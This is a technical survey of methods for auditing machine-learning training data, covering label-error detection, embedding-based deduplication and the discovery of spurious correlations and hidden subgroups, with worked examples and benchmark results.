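Take two well-separated classes, cats and dogs, in which a random 20% of the examples have the other class's label. The auditor checks the ten nearest neighbours of each example and flags it if at least six of them disagree with its label. All ten neighbours of a dog are dogs. If the dog has the right label, each neighbour disagrees with probability 0.2, and if it has the wrong one, with probability 0.8. The chance of a flag is

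P(flag) = Σ C(10, d) qᵈ (1 − q)¹⁰⁻ᵈ, summed over d = 6 to 10,

where q is the probability that one neighbour disagrees and C(10, d) is the number of ways to choose d neighbours out of ten. The formula gives 96.7% for wrong labels and 0.6% for right ones. Among 10,000 examples, the vote would find about 1,934 of the 2,000 errors and raise 51 false alarms.

Performance drops quickly as errors become more common. When 40% of the labels are wrong, the same rule finds only 63% of them and wrongly flags 17% of the correct ones.

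With more than two classes, the six-vote rule can flag many correct labels, a problem the auditor can avoid by comparing each label with the most common one among its neighbours. Suppose 60% of the labels in a ten-class dataset are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the other nine classes. Among a dog's neighbours, "dog" is the most common label, with 40% of the votes against less than 7% for any other. But most of the neighbours have some label other than "dog", so the six-vote rule flags most of the correctly labeled dogs too. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran a majority vote on CIFAR-10 images with 58.4% wrong labels, and it flagged 84.9% of the images.

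Real classes also overlap. Zhu, Dong and Liu (2021), in *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict*, measured how often an image and its nearest neighbours all belong to the same true class. Using vectors from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, they found that this held for 64% of images in CIFAR-10 but only 20% in CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The vote can still be right when some of the ten neighbours belong to other classes, but the more the classes overlap, the worse it does compared with the calculation above.

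### When a whole subgroup is wrong

The calculation assumes that errors are independent. Suppose a dataset contains 300 huskies, and annotators labeled them all "wolf". A husky's ten nearest neighbours are other huskies, also labeled "wolf", so the vote finds none of the 300 errors. The auditor would have to include about 600 neighbours per image before other dogs could outnumber the huskies. It is more practical to cluster the "wolf" class and inspect some images from each cluster, since the huskies may well form a separate group from the real wolves.

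*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) describes a two-year review of all 400,000 labels in a collection of scanned documents with 16 categories. About 10.5% of the labels were bad, and many of the errors followed a consistent pattern. Of the 3,878 "letters" that the reviewers relabeled, 84% were memos.

The collection also contains 494 pages with the text "image not available", and 375 of them have the label "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and every one predicted "advertisement" for all 54 of these pages in the test set, including 11 with other labels. A neighbour vote would probably make the same mistake, accepting the label on the 375 pages and suggesting "advertisement" for the rest, although no category fits a placeholder page. A person looking at the pages in the cluster would see the problem immediately.

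Deliberate errors can have the same effect, and *SAGE* notes that a neighbour vote gives no advantage against an attacker who manipulates labels.

### Methods that use representations

Deep k-nearest neighbours, which Bahri, Jiang and Gupta proposed in 2020, trains a classifier on the suspect data and compares the labels of examples that produce similar outputs. Because the classifier trains on the wrong labels along with the correct ones, it can memorise them.

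Zhu and colleagues designed SimiFeat to avoid that problem by taking vectors from a model that never saw the suspect labels. Its simpler version flags an example if its label differs from the most common one among its ten nearest neighbours. The other version ranks examples. If qⱼ is the share of neighbours with label j, an example with that label scores

qⱼ / √(Σ qₖ²),

where the sum runs over all labels. An example labeled "cat" scores 0.55 if 60% of its neighbours are labeled "dog" and 40% "cat". If the neighbours are 34% "cat", 33% "dog" and 33% "bird", it scores 0.59. The first example is more suspicious, although more of its neighbours agree with it, because they favour one particular alternative.

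SimiFeat then estimates how many labels in each class are wrong and flags that many of the lowest-scoring examples. It repeats the process 21 times with randomly altered copies of the images and keeps the flags that appear in more than half of the runs.

Three other methods use the geometry of the vectors differently. TopoFilter links neighbouring examples that share a label and keeps the largest connected group in each class. FINE finds the main direction of each class's vectors and flags examples that align poorly with it. Both could reject a correctly labelled subgroup that lies apart from the rest of its class. SelfClean trains an embedding model on the images without their labels, then compares each image's distance to the nearest image with the same label with its distance to the nearest image with a different label. The comparisons below don't include these three methods.

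A neighbour vote can also be the first stage of a longer procedure. Nguyen et al. (2026), in *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels*, train a classifier on the examples that pass the vote. They return a flagged example to the clean set if the classifier predicts its existing label. They then retrain the classifier on the larger set and repeat the check.

### Confident learning

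Confident learning uses predicted probabilities instead of distances. The auditor usually splits the data into several parts and, for each part, trains a classifier on all the others, so every example gets its probabilities from a classifier that wasn't trained on its label. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) describe the remaining steps in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*. The threshold for each class is the average predicted probability of that class among the examples with its label. An example labeled "cat" counts as a likely dog if its dog probability exceeds the dog threshold. If an example passes several thresholds, the auditor chooses the class with the highest probability among those that passed.

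Suppose the thresholds are 0.7 for cats and 0.8 for dogs. An example labeled "cat" counts as a dog if its dog probability is 0.85, but as neither if its dog probability is 0.75. Now suppose 1,000 examples are labeled "cat" and 900 of them pass a threshold, 810 as cats and 90 as dogs. Because 90 of the 900 count as dogs, the method estimates that 10% of the class, or 100 examples, are mislabeled. One variant then flags whichever 100 of the 1,000 have the lowest cat probability.

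Confident learning, like the neighbour vote, can miss labeling errors that follow a consistent pattern. Larson and Leach argue that when the same error recurs, the classifier learns it and assigns high confidence to the wrong labels. Holding examples out doesn't help, because the rest of the data contains the same error. In Pickler and colleagues' tests on clothing photographs, one class had 149 right labels and 1,185 wrong ones, and most detection methods did no better than chance on that class.

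### Results on human label errors

*LEMoN* (Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2024) provides the broadest direct comparison. Its labels for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 came from crowd workers, and about 40% of those labels are wrong. The other two datasets contain real errors from the web. The table shows F1 scores in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Mini-ImageNet | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
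| Confident learning | 88.2 | 73.7 | 37.7 | 39.9 |
| SimiFeat, simple vote | 88.4 | 72.8 | 55.1 | 43.3 |
| Deep k-nearest neighbours | 91.4 | 75.7 | 68.5 | 49.1 |
| LEMoN | 92.0 | 78.4 | 76.9 | 51.3 |
| Area under the margin | 92.9 | 81.1 | 68.3 | 47.2 |

LEMoN, Zhang and colleagues' own method, combines neighbour comparisons with the distance between an image and its label's text in CLIP's shared image-text space. The version in the table needs some examples with known errors to tune its settings. Area under the margin measures, throughout training, how far the model's score for the recorded label exceeds its highest score for any other label. It doesn't use neighbours.

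Confident learning and SimiFeat did about equally well on the crowd workers' labels, and SimiFeat did better on the web labels. A version of deep k-nearest neighbours that needs no classifier trained on the suspect labels beat both in every comparison. Part of its lead may come from how F1 was calculated, because methods that produce a graded score were evaluated at the best possible threshold, while SimiFeat and confident learning set their own.

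Other comparisons rank the methods differently. On crowd workers' labels for CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues reported F1 scores of 87% for SimiFeat, 83% for their own version of deep k-nearest neighbours and 70% for confident learning, all with CLIP vectors. But *Class-wise Autoencoders Measure Classification Difficulty And Detect Label Mistakes* (2024), which also tested the methods on identical vectors, found that confident learning consistently matched or beat SimiFeat.

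The choice of embedding model can matter more than the choice of method. SimiFeat's F1 score on the CIFAR-10 labels was 60% with vectors from a network trained on CIFAR-100 images, 87% with CLIP, and 98% with a network trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels. An auditor doesn't have that last network, but the scores show how much detection depends on whether the vectors separate the true classes.

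### Artificial errors are easier to find

Researchers often test these methods by changing labels at random, so they know which ones are wrong. Pickler and colleagues compared such artificial errors with real ones. They let each method flag as many examples as there were errors and measured the share of errors it missed. The last column shows the most consistent method in their benchmark. This method averages the model's predicted probabilities over all passes through the training data, then compares the average for the recorded class with the highest average among the other classes.

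| Labels | Wrong labels | Missed by confident learning | Missed by averaged predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random errors | 20% | 9.3% | 7.2% |
| CIFAR-10, each class confused with one other | 20% | 33.1% | 6.1% |
| CIFAR-10, human labels, majority of three | 9% | 37.4% | 23.4% |
| CIFAR-10, human labels, worst of three | 40% | 16.5% | 12.6% |
| Clothing1M, web labels | 38% | 38.4% | 28.4% |
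| Food-101N, web labels | 19% | 44.7% | 35.1% |

The rows are not fully comparable, because errors are harder to pick out when they are rarer. But the food photographs and CIFAR-10 with random errors had nearly the same error rate, and both methods still missed about five times as many errors on the food photographs. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) found a similar gap for labeled objects within images, where every method it tested did poorly on real errors.

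People tend to confuse similar things, which partly explains the gap. In the crowd workers' labels for CIFAR-100, 35% of the wrong labels were classes from the same broader group as the true one. Li and colleagues' detection method found 28% of these errors and 54% of the others. On images where fewer than 90% of annotators had chosen the true class, it found at most 18% of the errors.

An auditor who plants errors to test a method should plant plausible ones. *Embeddings based Anomaly Detection for Cleaning Global Crop Type Reference Datasets* (2026) swaps a field's label for another crop that grows in the same area. The auditor can also use labels from imperfect automatic rules, which *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) describes as closer to real errors than randomly flipped labels.

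### When the model has memorised the errors

Li and colleagues measured how much memorisation weakens a neighbour vote on the suspect model's own vectors. They trained an image classifier on human labels for CIFAR-10 and ran the vote early and late in training. By the end of training, the classifier reproduced nearly all of the wrong labels.

| Human labels | Truly wrong | Flagged by the vote after 2 passes | Flagged by the vote after 40 passes |
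|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | 8.3% | 9.0% | 0.9% |
| One annotator | 16.5% | 17.6% | 3.1% |
| Worst of three | 39.4% | 45.0% | 9.0% |

After 40 passes through the data, the vote made a dataset with 8.3% wrong labels look almost clean. The vectors of the mislabeled images had also moved away from their true class. In the image datasets with known true classes, the nearest class other than the recorded one was the true class for at most 8% of the mislabeled images. For CIFAR-10, a random guess among the nine other classes would be right more often, about 11% of the time. So the vectors can't be used to correct the labels either.

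The simplest remedy is to use a saved copy of the model from early in training. On the worst-of-three labels, each example's loss separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUROC of 0.98 after two passes through the data and 0.76 after 40. If no early copy exists, the auditor can take vectors from an independent embedding model.

Li and colleagues offer a third option, which needs only the final model and its training data. It relies on the pattern of each example's gradient across the weights, which still carries information when the gradient itself has shrunk. For an example with label y, the gradient is

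g = −(1 − p) ∇φ,

where p is the probability that the model gives to y, and φ is the score of y minus a weighted average of the other classes' scores, with the weights held fixed. Dividing the absolute values in g by their sum cancels the factor 1 − p, which memorisation pushes towards zero, and leaves only the pattern.

The method averages these patterns for each class. It then gives every example the label of the most similar other class, recomputes its pattern, and flags the example if the new label fits better than the old one. On the worst-of-three labels, the method had an AUROC of 0.965 after 40 passes, compared with 0.758 for the neighbour vote. It found 72% of the wrong labels, and 97% of its flags were correct. Across 11 sets of noisy image labels, it separated wrong from right labels about as well as confident learning. It took 14 seconds for 5,000 images, while confident learning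 needed about 23 minutes to train four more models. It did much worse on text, with an average AUROC of 0.72.

### Rare but correct examples

A correctly labeled example can look mislabeled if few others resemble it. Suppose a dataset contains five photographs of hairless cats, all correctly labeled, whose vectors lie close together among those of dogs. Of each photograph's ten nearest neighbours, only four are labeled "cat" and the other six are dogs, so the vote flags all five photographs. With six such photographs, each would have five neighbours labeled "cat", and the vote would flag none of them. Using fewer neighbours makes the vote less likely to flag small groups like this, but more sensitive to random labeling errors nearby.

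Methods based on predictions have a similar weakness. Zhu and colleagues point out that a network may find a rare, correct example harder to learn than a common type of error, so the correct example can look more suspicious than the error. Zhang and colleagues warn that flags may fall disproportionately on rare concepts, under-represented languages and images of minority groups, and that deleting the flagged examples could bias the resulting model. They recommend sending these examples to an expert instead of removing them automatically.

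### How often people agreed with the flags

Zhang and colleagues also ran LEMoN on four datasets with their original labels and captions, and checked the 200 most suspicious examples in each by hand. For comparison, they ran a simpler method that uses only the distance between image and text. The person checking didn't know which method had selected an example.

| Dataset | LEMoN flags that were truly wrong | Simpler method's flags that were truly wrong |
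|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.0% | 5.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.5% | 11.0% |
| Flickr30k captions | 41.0% | 32.5% |
| MSCOCO captions | 25.5% | 19.5% |

Of the 200 CIFAR-10 images that LEMoN ranked as most likely to be mislabeled, 180 had the right label. LEMoN had done far better on crowd workers' labels for the same dataset, but about 40% of those labels were wrong, and precision falls when errors are rare.

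People who check labels don't always agree either. In Larson and Leach's review, agreement on a sample of 1,500 documents was 0.74, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. About half of the bad labels were on documents that fitted none of the 16 categories, and another seventh were on documents that fitted more than one. Neither a neighbour vote nor confident learning can suggest a correct label for a document that fits no category.

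## Finding duplicates and near-duplicates

An auditor can search for copies with almost any embedding model, but deciding what counts as a duplicate is harder. Exact copies match in every character or pixel. Near copies share most of their wording, like a news story with a new headline, or come from the same photograph, like a picture and its cropped version. Other pairs have the same content but little surface similarity, like an article and its translation.

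*SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes duplicates from redundant data. Two crops of one photograph are duplicates, while photographs of two golden retrievers in different parks are redundant, because the second adds little to what a model can learn from the first. A similarity search has no built-in boundary between the two cases, so a loose enough cut-off will remove redundant data along with duplicates.

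### What hashing catches

A hash function turns a file into a short code. Identical files get identical codes, so finding exact copies takes one pass through the data and no model. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, used this method to reduce twelve years of web pages from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. But changing a single character changes the code, so the method misses near-duplicates.

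MinHash, which *SEDD* (2025) describes as a standard approach, catches many near copies in text. It breaks each document into overlapping runs of words and compares documents by the Jaccard similarity J of their runs. MinHash hashes every run and keeps the smallest value, and the smallest values of two documents agree with probability J. Repeating this with different hash functions gives each document a list of values. The program cuts the list into bands and matches documents that agree on at least one whole band. Armingaud and Besançon (2025), in *ManufactuBERT*, used 20 bands of 20 values, for which the chance of a match is

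1 − (1 − J²⁰)²⁰.

This is 92% for J = 0.9, but only 21% for J = 0.8 and 2% for J = 0.7.

A page of 200 words contains 196 runs of five words. Changing one word in the middle alters five of them, so the two versions share 191 of 201 runs (Jaccard similarity J = 0.95) and almost certainly match. Changing ten words that are far apart alters 50 runs, which lowers J to 0.59, and the pair is almost certainly missed.

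Li, Zhou and colleagues still found many near-duplicate pages after running MinHash. Some had the same text around different numbers, such as tax-rate pages for different places and salary calculators for different states. Some clusters contained hundreds of thousands of documents, and duplicates made up as much as 99.96% of a cluster. Other near-duplicates were repeated crawls of the same web address with small updates. MinHash had reduced the filtered corpus from 23.3 billion documents to 8.0 billion, and a search based on representations then removed 19% of the remainder.

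### SemDeDup step by step

SemDeDup, a method by Abbas and colleagues, first uses a pretrained model to turn each item into a vector. They used CLIP for images and, for text, the last token's activations in the last layer of a small language model. Next, k-means splits the vectors into clusters. They used 50,000 clusters for 440 million captioned images from LAION, a collection gathered from the web, and 11,000 for text. The method then computes the cosine similarity of every pair within a cluster and treats a pair as duplicates if the similarity is at least 1 − ε. Comparing items only within clusters saves computation, since comparing all pairs would take about 40,000 times as many calculations. Finally, the method keeps the item least similar to the cluster's centre from each group of duplicates and deletes the others. Keeping a random item worked just as well.

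The researchers chose ε by trying values on a tenth of the clusters until the method removed the share of data they wanted, not by checking whether pairs were really duplicates. Their results therefore show how much data a model can do without, but they don't measure how many of the deletions were correct.

At a cut-off of 0.97, half of the images in LAION had at least one duplicate. One cluster contained about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag, and another about 318,000 copies of an "Image not found" icon. The table shows how well CLIP models trained on the remaining data classified ImageNet photographs, without training on ImageNet's labels.

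| Data kept | Accuracy after SemDeDup | Accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 68.7% | 68.7% |
| 80% | 68.8% | 68.3% |
| 63% (random: 60%) | 68.7% | 66.1% |
| 50% | 68.3% | – |
| 40% | 66.9% | 64.8% |
| 20% | 60.2% | 58.9% |

Part of the drop at the bottom of the table comes from shorter training. Every model made 32 passes through its data, so a smaller dataset meant fewer steps. When trained for as many steps as the full-data model, the 40% version reached 68.4% and the 50% version reached 68.9%.

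Results on individual tasks changed much more. With 63% of the data, accuracy fell by 6.4 points on satellite images and rose by 15.3 on handwritten digits. But deleting a random fifth of the data also changed these scores, by −3.9 and +10.6 points, so much of the change is probably noise.

The gains on text were smaller because most repeated passages had already been removed from the corpus, C4. Models trained on the 80% of C4 that SemDeDup kept performed as well as models trained on the 96% kept by an earlier near-duplicate filter. By training longer on the reduced text, the researchers could use 10% to 15% less computation to match the performance of a model trained on the full text.

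Since these 2023 results, the method has become a routine tool. NVIDIA includes it in its data-curation software. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) applied it to video, removing about 30% of the training data and keeping the highest-resolution copy of each duplicate. Armingaud and Besançon ran MinHash and then SemDeDup on 21 million web documents about manufacturing. This removed about 80% of the documents and cut training time by a third, while the average score on six tasks rose slightly, from 82.45 to 82.63. Removing the same share of LAION had lowered performance by 8.5 points, so the amount that can safely be removed from one corpus is a poor guide to the amount for another. The manufacturing texts came from web snapshots that had been deduplicated separately, which left many duplicates across snapshots.

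### The cars in CIFAR-10

Duplicates can survive for years in a heavily used dataset. Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2022), in *Unsupervised visualization of image datasets using contrastive learning*, found a group of them with t-SimCNE, a method that trains a network to place images directly on a plane without using their labels. The network receives two randomly altered versions of each image, with different crops or colours for example. If dᵢⱼ is the distance on the map between the two versions i and j, training lowers

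−log [(1 + dᵢⱼ²)⁻¹ / Σₖ (1 + dᵢₖ²)⁻¹],

where the sum runs over all the other pictures in the batch. This pulls the two versions together and pushes other pictures away. The network therefore learns to ignore crops and colour shifts, which are the usual differences between near-duplicates.

On the map of all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, a thin, unusually dense strip of cars lay apart from the rest. It contained 163 almost identical pictures of three cars. The strip's density helped reveal the duplicates, but t-SNE and UMAP maps often hide differences in density. Such oddities were harder to notice when Böhm and colleagues drew a t-SNE map of vectors from a similar network with 128 outputs.

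Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller had checked CIFAR-10 for label errors in 2021 and missed these cars. Label checks are poorly suited to finding them, because the label "automobile" is correct and every copy's neighbours have the same label.

Böhm and colleagues compare their 163 images with the 55 duplicates that an earlier search had found in the automobile class. That search, described in *Do we train on test data?* (Barz and Denzler, 2019), used a network trained on CIFAR-10 to find the nearest training image for each test image. It also looked for duplicates within the test set, but not within the training set, so the two counts measure different things. The test set is a sixth of CIFAR-10. If the 163 cars were spread evenly, only about 27 would be test images, and the earlier search could have found all of them. The map's contribution was to show repeats within the training data.

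Barz and Denzler's search showed how duplicates distort test results. About 3% of CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of CIFAR-100 test images had duplicates. One network made no errors on the CIFAR-10 test images that had a duplicate in the training set, compared with an error rate of 5.3% on the whole test set. When Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images, error rates rose by an average of 0.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 on CIFAR-100, though the ranking of the networks barely changed.

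### Why a single cut-off fails

Barz and Denzler inspected their pairs by hand because a distance threshold would have produced too many false positives. The number of near-duplicates found can depend heavily on the rule. CIFAR-10 came from a collection of 80 million small images. *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020) notes that under one earlier definition this collection contained nearly 14 million near-duplicates of 10,000 CIFAR test images. A stricter rule that combined pixel distance with two measures of visual similarity removed 24,000 images for CIFAR-10.

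A small example shows why moving the cut-off may not help. Leaflet A gives the maximum dose of a medicine for adults as 40 mg. Leaflet B has the same text, except that it gives the maximum for children as 4 mg. Page C is a copy of leaflet A on another website, surrounded by menus and advertisements. Suppose the embedding model uses one number for the shared text, one for each dose and one for the page layout:

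| Document | Shared text | Adult dose | Child dose | Layout | Similarity to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | √19 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | √19 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| C | √19 | 1 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.94 |

The dot product of A and B is 19, and each has a squared length of 20, so their cosine similarity is 19/20 = 0.95. With a cut-off of 0.95, the program deletes B, the only leaflet with the child's dose, and keeps C, the redundant copy. Lowering the cut-off to 0.94 deletes both, and raising it to 0.96 keeps both. No cut-off removes C and keeps B, because the shared text dominates the vectors and the layout affects them more than the dose does.

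Real technical documents have the same problem, since pages in one specialised field share much of their vocabulary. Li, Zhou and colleagues tested four embedding models. Even with the best, EmbeddingGemma-300m, 37.5% of pairs with a similarity between 0.99 and 1 were not really duplicates. Between 0.95 and 0.96, the share was 54.5%. The same similarity score can mean different things in different models, so a cut-off chosen for one doesn't carry over to another.

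### Weighted votes

Li, Zhou and colleagues replaced the hard cut-off with a points system. Within each k-means cluster, the program works through the documents in batches. If the similarity between two documents in a batch exceeds a strict threshold, it drops the later one. For each remaining document in the batch, it then adds points to the documents that resemble it, with more points for higher similarity. The program deletes a document once its total reaches 10.

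| Cosine similarity | Points | Not duplicates, judged by one pair | Not duplicates, judged by votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99–1.00 | 8 | 37.5% | 28.0% |
| 0.98–0.99 | 7 | 34.8% | 21.9% |
| 0.96–0.98 | 6 | 42.2% | 23.1% |
| 0.95–0.96 | 5 | 54.5% | 29.7% |
| 0.94–0.95 | 4 | 65.8% | 35.5% |
| 0.92–0.94 | 3 | 71.6% | 34.5% |
| 0.90–0.92 | 2 | 85.0% | 44.4% |

The last two columns, which the paper calls false-positive rates, measure the share of matches that were wrong (one minus precision). Voting lowered that share at every level, but more than a fifth of matches were wrong even at the best level.

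In the example, leaflet B gets five points from A and survives. If the corpus also contains a leaflet for older adults with a similarity of 0.95 to B, B gets another five points and the program deletes it. Voting therefore protects a distinct document with one close neighbour, but not one in a large group of similar documents. This works for the tax-rate pages if the aim is to stop a model from learning the template hundreds of thousands of times, but less well if the model should know the tax rates. The method can also miss real copies, because a document with only one close match gets at most eight points. The program removes such a copy only if both documents are in the same batch and their similarity exceeds the strict threshold.

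Voting may not have protected technical documents as well as intended. Science, technology, engineering and mathematics made up 25.1% of the corpus before this step and 19.5% after it. If those shares hold for the whole corpus, the step removed about 37% of the technical documents and 13% of the others. Some of this difference may be legitimate, since calculators and reference tables are often built from templates. In a test, a model with 3 billion parameters performed worse without the semantic step, so the deletions helped on balance, though losing a few rare facts would barely change an average score.

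### Copies on either side of a border

SemDeDup and the voting method compare documents only within a k-means cluster, so they can miss near-duplicates close to a border between clusters. Suppose two cluster centres lie at 0 and 10 on a line, so the border is at 5. Two copies at 4.99 and 5.01 are almost identical, but neither method compares them because they fall in different clusters.

To estimate how many duplicates are missed this way, Abbas and colleagues also compared the images in 2,000 clusters with those in each cluster's 20 nearest clusters.

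| LAION data kept | Duplicates missed, 10,000 clusters | Duplicates missed, 50,000 clusters | Duplicates missed, 70,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 4.7% | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| 50% | 8.7% | 9.4% | 9.9% |
| 40% | 9.2% | 11.0% | 11.7% |

A looser cut-off misses more pairs because it accepts pairs that lie farther apart, and these are more likely to fall in different clusters. Using more clusters also creates more borders between them, though the effect is small. The true losses could be slightly higher, since the check did not cover more distant clusters.

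Missing 5% of the duplicates hardly matters for training efficiency, but it matters more when an auditor wants to remove every copy of a test question or a private document. In that case, the auditor can compare the item directly with the whole corpus, or at least with the neighbouring clusters. Running k-means again from different starting centres should also help, because the cluster borders will move. Borders also cause a problem for voting, since a document whose close matches lie in two clusters gets points from only one of them.

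### When repeats harm a model, and when removing them does

The harm from repeated documents depends on how many times each one appears. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained language models on text of which a fixed 10% came from repeated documents, and varied the number of copies of each document. Models performed worst at an intermediate number of copies. For the largest model, with 344 million parameters, this was about 155 copies each of documents totalling 4.5 million tokens. The loss rose by only a few percent, but a model trained without repeats could have reached the same loss with 67% of the computation.

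The researchers think an intermediate number of copies does the most harm because the model trades off memorising the repeated text against learning patterns that apply elsewhere. A few copies of many documents have much the same effect as fresh text, and a tiny set repeated thousands of times takes little capacity to memorise. Between these extremes, memorising takes up much more of the model's capacity. The most harmful number of copies also fell as models grew, from about 1,400 at 34 million parameters to 155 at 344 million. An auditor therefore can't assume that the largest cluster of copies does the most damage. These experiments used exact copies and small models, so they don't establish a safe number of copies for a current large model.

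Repeats in meaning should also matter more to stronger models. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* gives a formula for the number of independent examples that n documents are worth if they express K different meanings equally often:

n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K).

Here ρ is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the training effects of two documents with the same meaning. Ten million documents with one million meanings are worth about five million examples when ρ is 0.1, but about one million when ρ is 0.9. The paper also reports a search for nearest neighbours among up to 100 million web documents. Beyond about 10 million documents, close neighbours became more common much faster than the trend in smaller samples predicted. In a corpus of synthetic text, this acceleration began at about a tenth of that size.

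However, Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2025) warn in *xGen-small Technical Report* that too much deduplication can lower quality, probably because documents that many sites copy tend to be better than average. Their own tests supported this, though they say that formal evidence is limited. They keep several variants from each group of near-duplicates and record how often the document appeared, on how many sites and in how many crawls. When they assemble the training data, they can then decide how often to use each document and include several versions of a good one that is worth repeating.

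## Finding spurious correlations and hidden subgroups

A model can rely on a shortcut, like the water in the waterbird photographs, even when its training data has correct labels and no duplicates. A backdoor is a shortcut that someone planted, but most of the shortcuts below arose by accident.

An auditor who suspects that a model uses a shortcut, such as recognizing waterbirds by the water around them, needs separate evidence for three claims. The first is that the pattern exists in the data, which the auditor can check by counting photographs. The second is that the trained model uses the pattern, which the auditor can test by changing the water and leaving the bird alone. The third is that using the pattern does harm, which depends on the pictures people later give the model. A model that relies on water can perform well for years if none of those pictures show a waterbird on land.

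### Why a shortcut can split a class

A model can give pictures in one class the same label for different reasons. Suppose it represents each of four horse photographs by three numbers: one for the horse's shape, one for a tag naming the photograph's source, and one for the brightness of the sky. Only two of the photographs have the tag. The last layer computes the "horse" score by giving shape and tag a weight of 1 and brightness a weight of 0.

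| Photograph | Representation (shape, tag, sky) | Contributions to the "horse" score |
|---|---|---|
| A: no tag, bright sky | (2, 0, 5) | (2, 0, 0) |
| B: no tag, dark sky | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| C: tag, bright sky | (1, 2, 5) | (1, 2, 0) |
| D: tag, dark sky | (1, 2, 0) | (1, 2, 0) |

With k = 2, the best k-means solution on the representations groups A with C and B with D, because the sky separates the photographs more than the tag does. The best solution on the contributions groups A with B and C with D, so the tagged photographs form their own cluster. The sky doesn't affect this second clustering because the model doesn't use it for this label.

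The tag splits the horse class into clusters only because some of the photographs lack it. Training can blur this split because it pulls each class's vectors towards their mean, an effect Papyan and colleagues measured.

### SpRAy and the horse photographs

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which clusters images by how much each pixel contributed to the class score instead of by the model's internal representations. For each image in a class, they passed the class score back through the model and divided it among the pixels to make a heatmap. They then shrank the heatmaps to a common size and ran spectral clustering, which links each heatmap to the most similar ones and cuts the resulting graph where the links are weakest.

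The method was applied to an older type of classifier, not a deep network, trained on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried a source tag. The heatmaps for the horse class fell into four clusters. One centred on the horse and rider, and another on hurdles and similar surroundings. The other two centred on the tag, one for upright photographs and one for wide ones, because the tag sat in a different place in each. A shortcut whose position varies from picture to picture would be harder to find this way.

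To test whether the classifier used the tag, the researchers removed it from a horse photograph, and the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. Benchmark accuracy hadn't revealed the problem because the test photographs carried the same tag. The errors would appear only with photographs from elsewhere. A deep network tested on the same benchmark relied on the horse and rider instead, so not every model learns a pattern that is in the data.

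### GEORGE

GEORGE, which Sohoni and colleagues published in 2020, goes from clusters straight to retraining. It trains an ordinary classifier, reduces the representations of each class with UMAP, and clusters them into subgroups. It then trains a second model to minimise

max over subgroups g of (average loss on g).

Suppose one subgroup makes up 95% of the data and has a loss of 0.2, while the other makes up 5% and has a loss of 0.9. The ordinary average is 0.235, so the small subgroup hardly affects it. GEORGE's objective is 0.9, which can be lowered only by doing better on the small subgroup. On the image datasets that Sohoni and colleagues tried, GEORGE raised accuracy on the worst subgroup by up to 22 percentage points over ordinary training, without subgroup labels.

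The gain shows that the clusters were useful, but it doesn't show what the examples in each cluster had in common. GEORGE doesn't include a step where a person looks at them. This is risky if a cluster consists of mislabeled examples, because the new objective then gives the most weight to fitting the wrong labels. An auditor who wants to correct the data still has to inspect the clusters.

### Clustering with the errors in view

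A slice is a group of examples that share a feature and on which a model performs unusually badly. Slice discovery methods look for these groups by clustering examples together with information about the model's mistakes. They usually run on held-out data because a model makes few mistakes on its training examples.

Domino, from 2022, takes its image vectors from CLIP and fits a mixture model. If z is an image's vector, y its label and ŷ the prediction of the model under audit, the image belongs to slice j with a probability proportional to

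P(j) × P(z | j) × [P(y | j) × P(ŷ | j)]^γ.

The user sets γ. At γ = 0, this is an ordinary mixture that ignores the model's mistakes. Suppose an image of a train fits two slices equally well by appearance and label, but the model misses the train in 80% of the images in one slice and 20% in the other. If the model also missed this train, the odds that the image belongs to the first slice are 4 to 1 at γ = 1 and 16 to 1 at γ = 2. A larger γ therefore yields slices with more errors, but the images in each slice may look less alike.

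PlaneSpot reduces the audited model's last-layer vectors to two dimensions, adds the model's confidence as a third dimension, and fits a mixture model to the result. Its clusters are therefore affected by the distortions that the reduction introduces.

### Grouping errors by their source in the training data

Influence embeddings group errors that the same training examples help to cause. Wang and colleagues compared them with Domino on 1,235 models with planted faults. For each discovered slice, they measured the share of the ten top-ranked examples that belonged to the true slice. When the fault was a spurious correlation, influence embeddings scored 0.55 on natural images (0.45 for Domino), 0.62 on medical images (0.60) and 0.65 on medical time series (0.55). Even with influence embeddings, about four of the ten examples an auditor would look at first did not belong to the true slice.

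A second benchmark uses artificial pictures. The model has to detect a square in them, and it fails under certain planted conditions. Influence embeddings found 91% of these conditions, PlaneSpot 85% and Domino 64%. But influence embeddings also had a higher false discovery rate, 15% compared with 7% for the other two.

The method can also rank training examples by how much they raise the loss on a slice. Wang and colleagues call the highest-ranked examples the slice's opponents. In a test on ImageNet photographs, one slice mixed vine snakes with analogue clocks. Its opponents all showed a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake.

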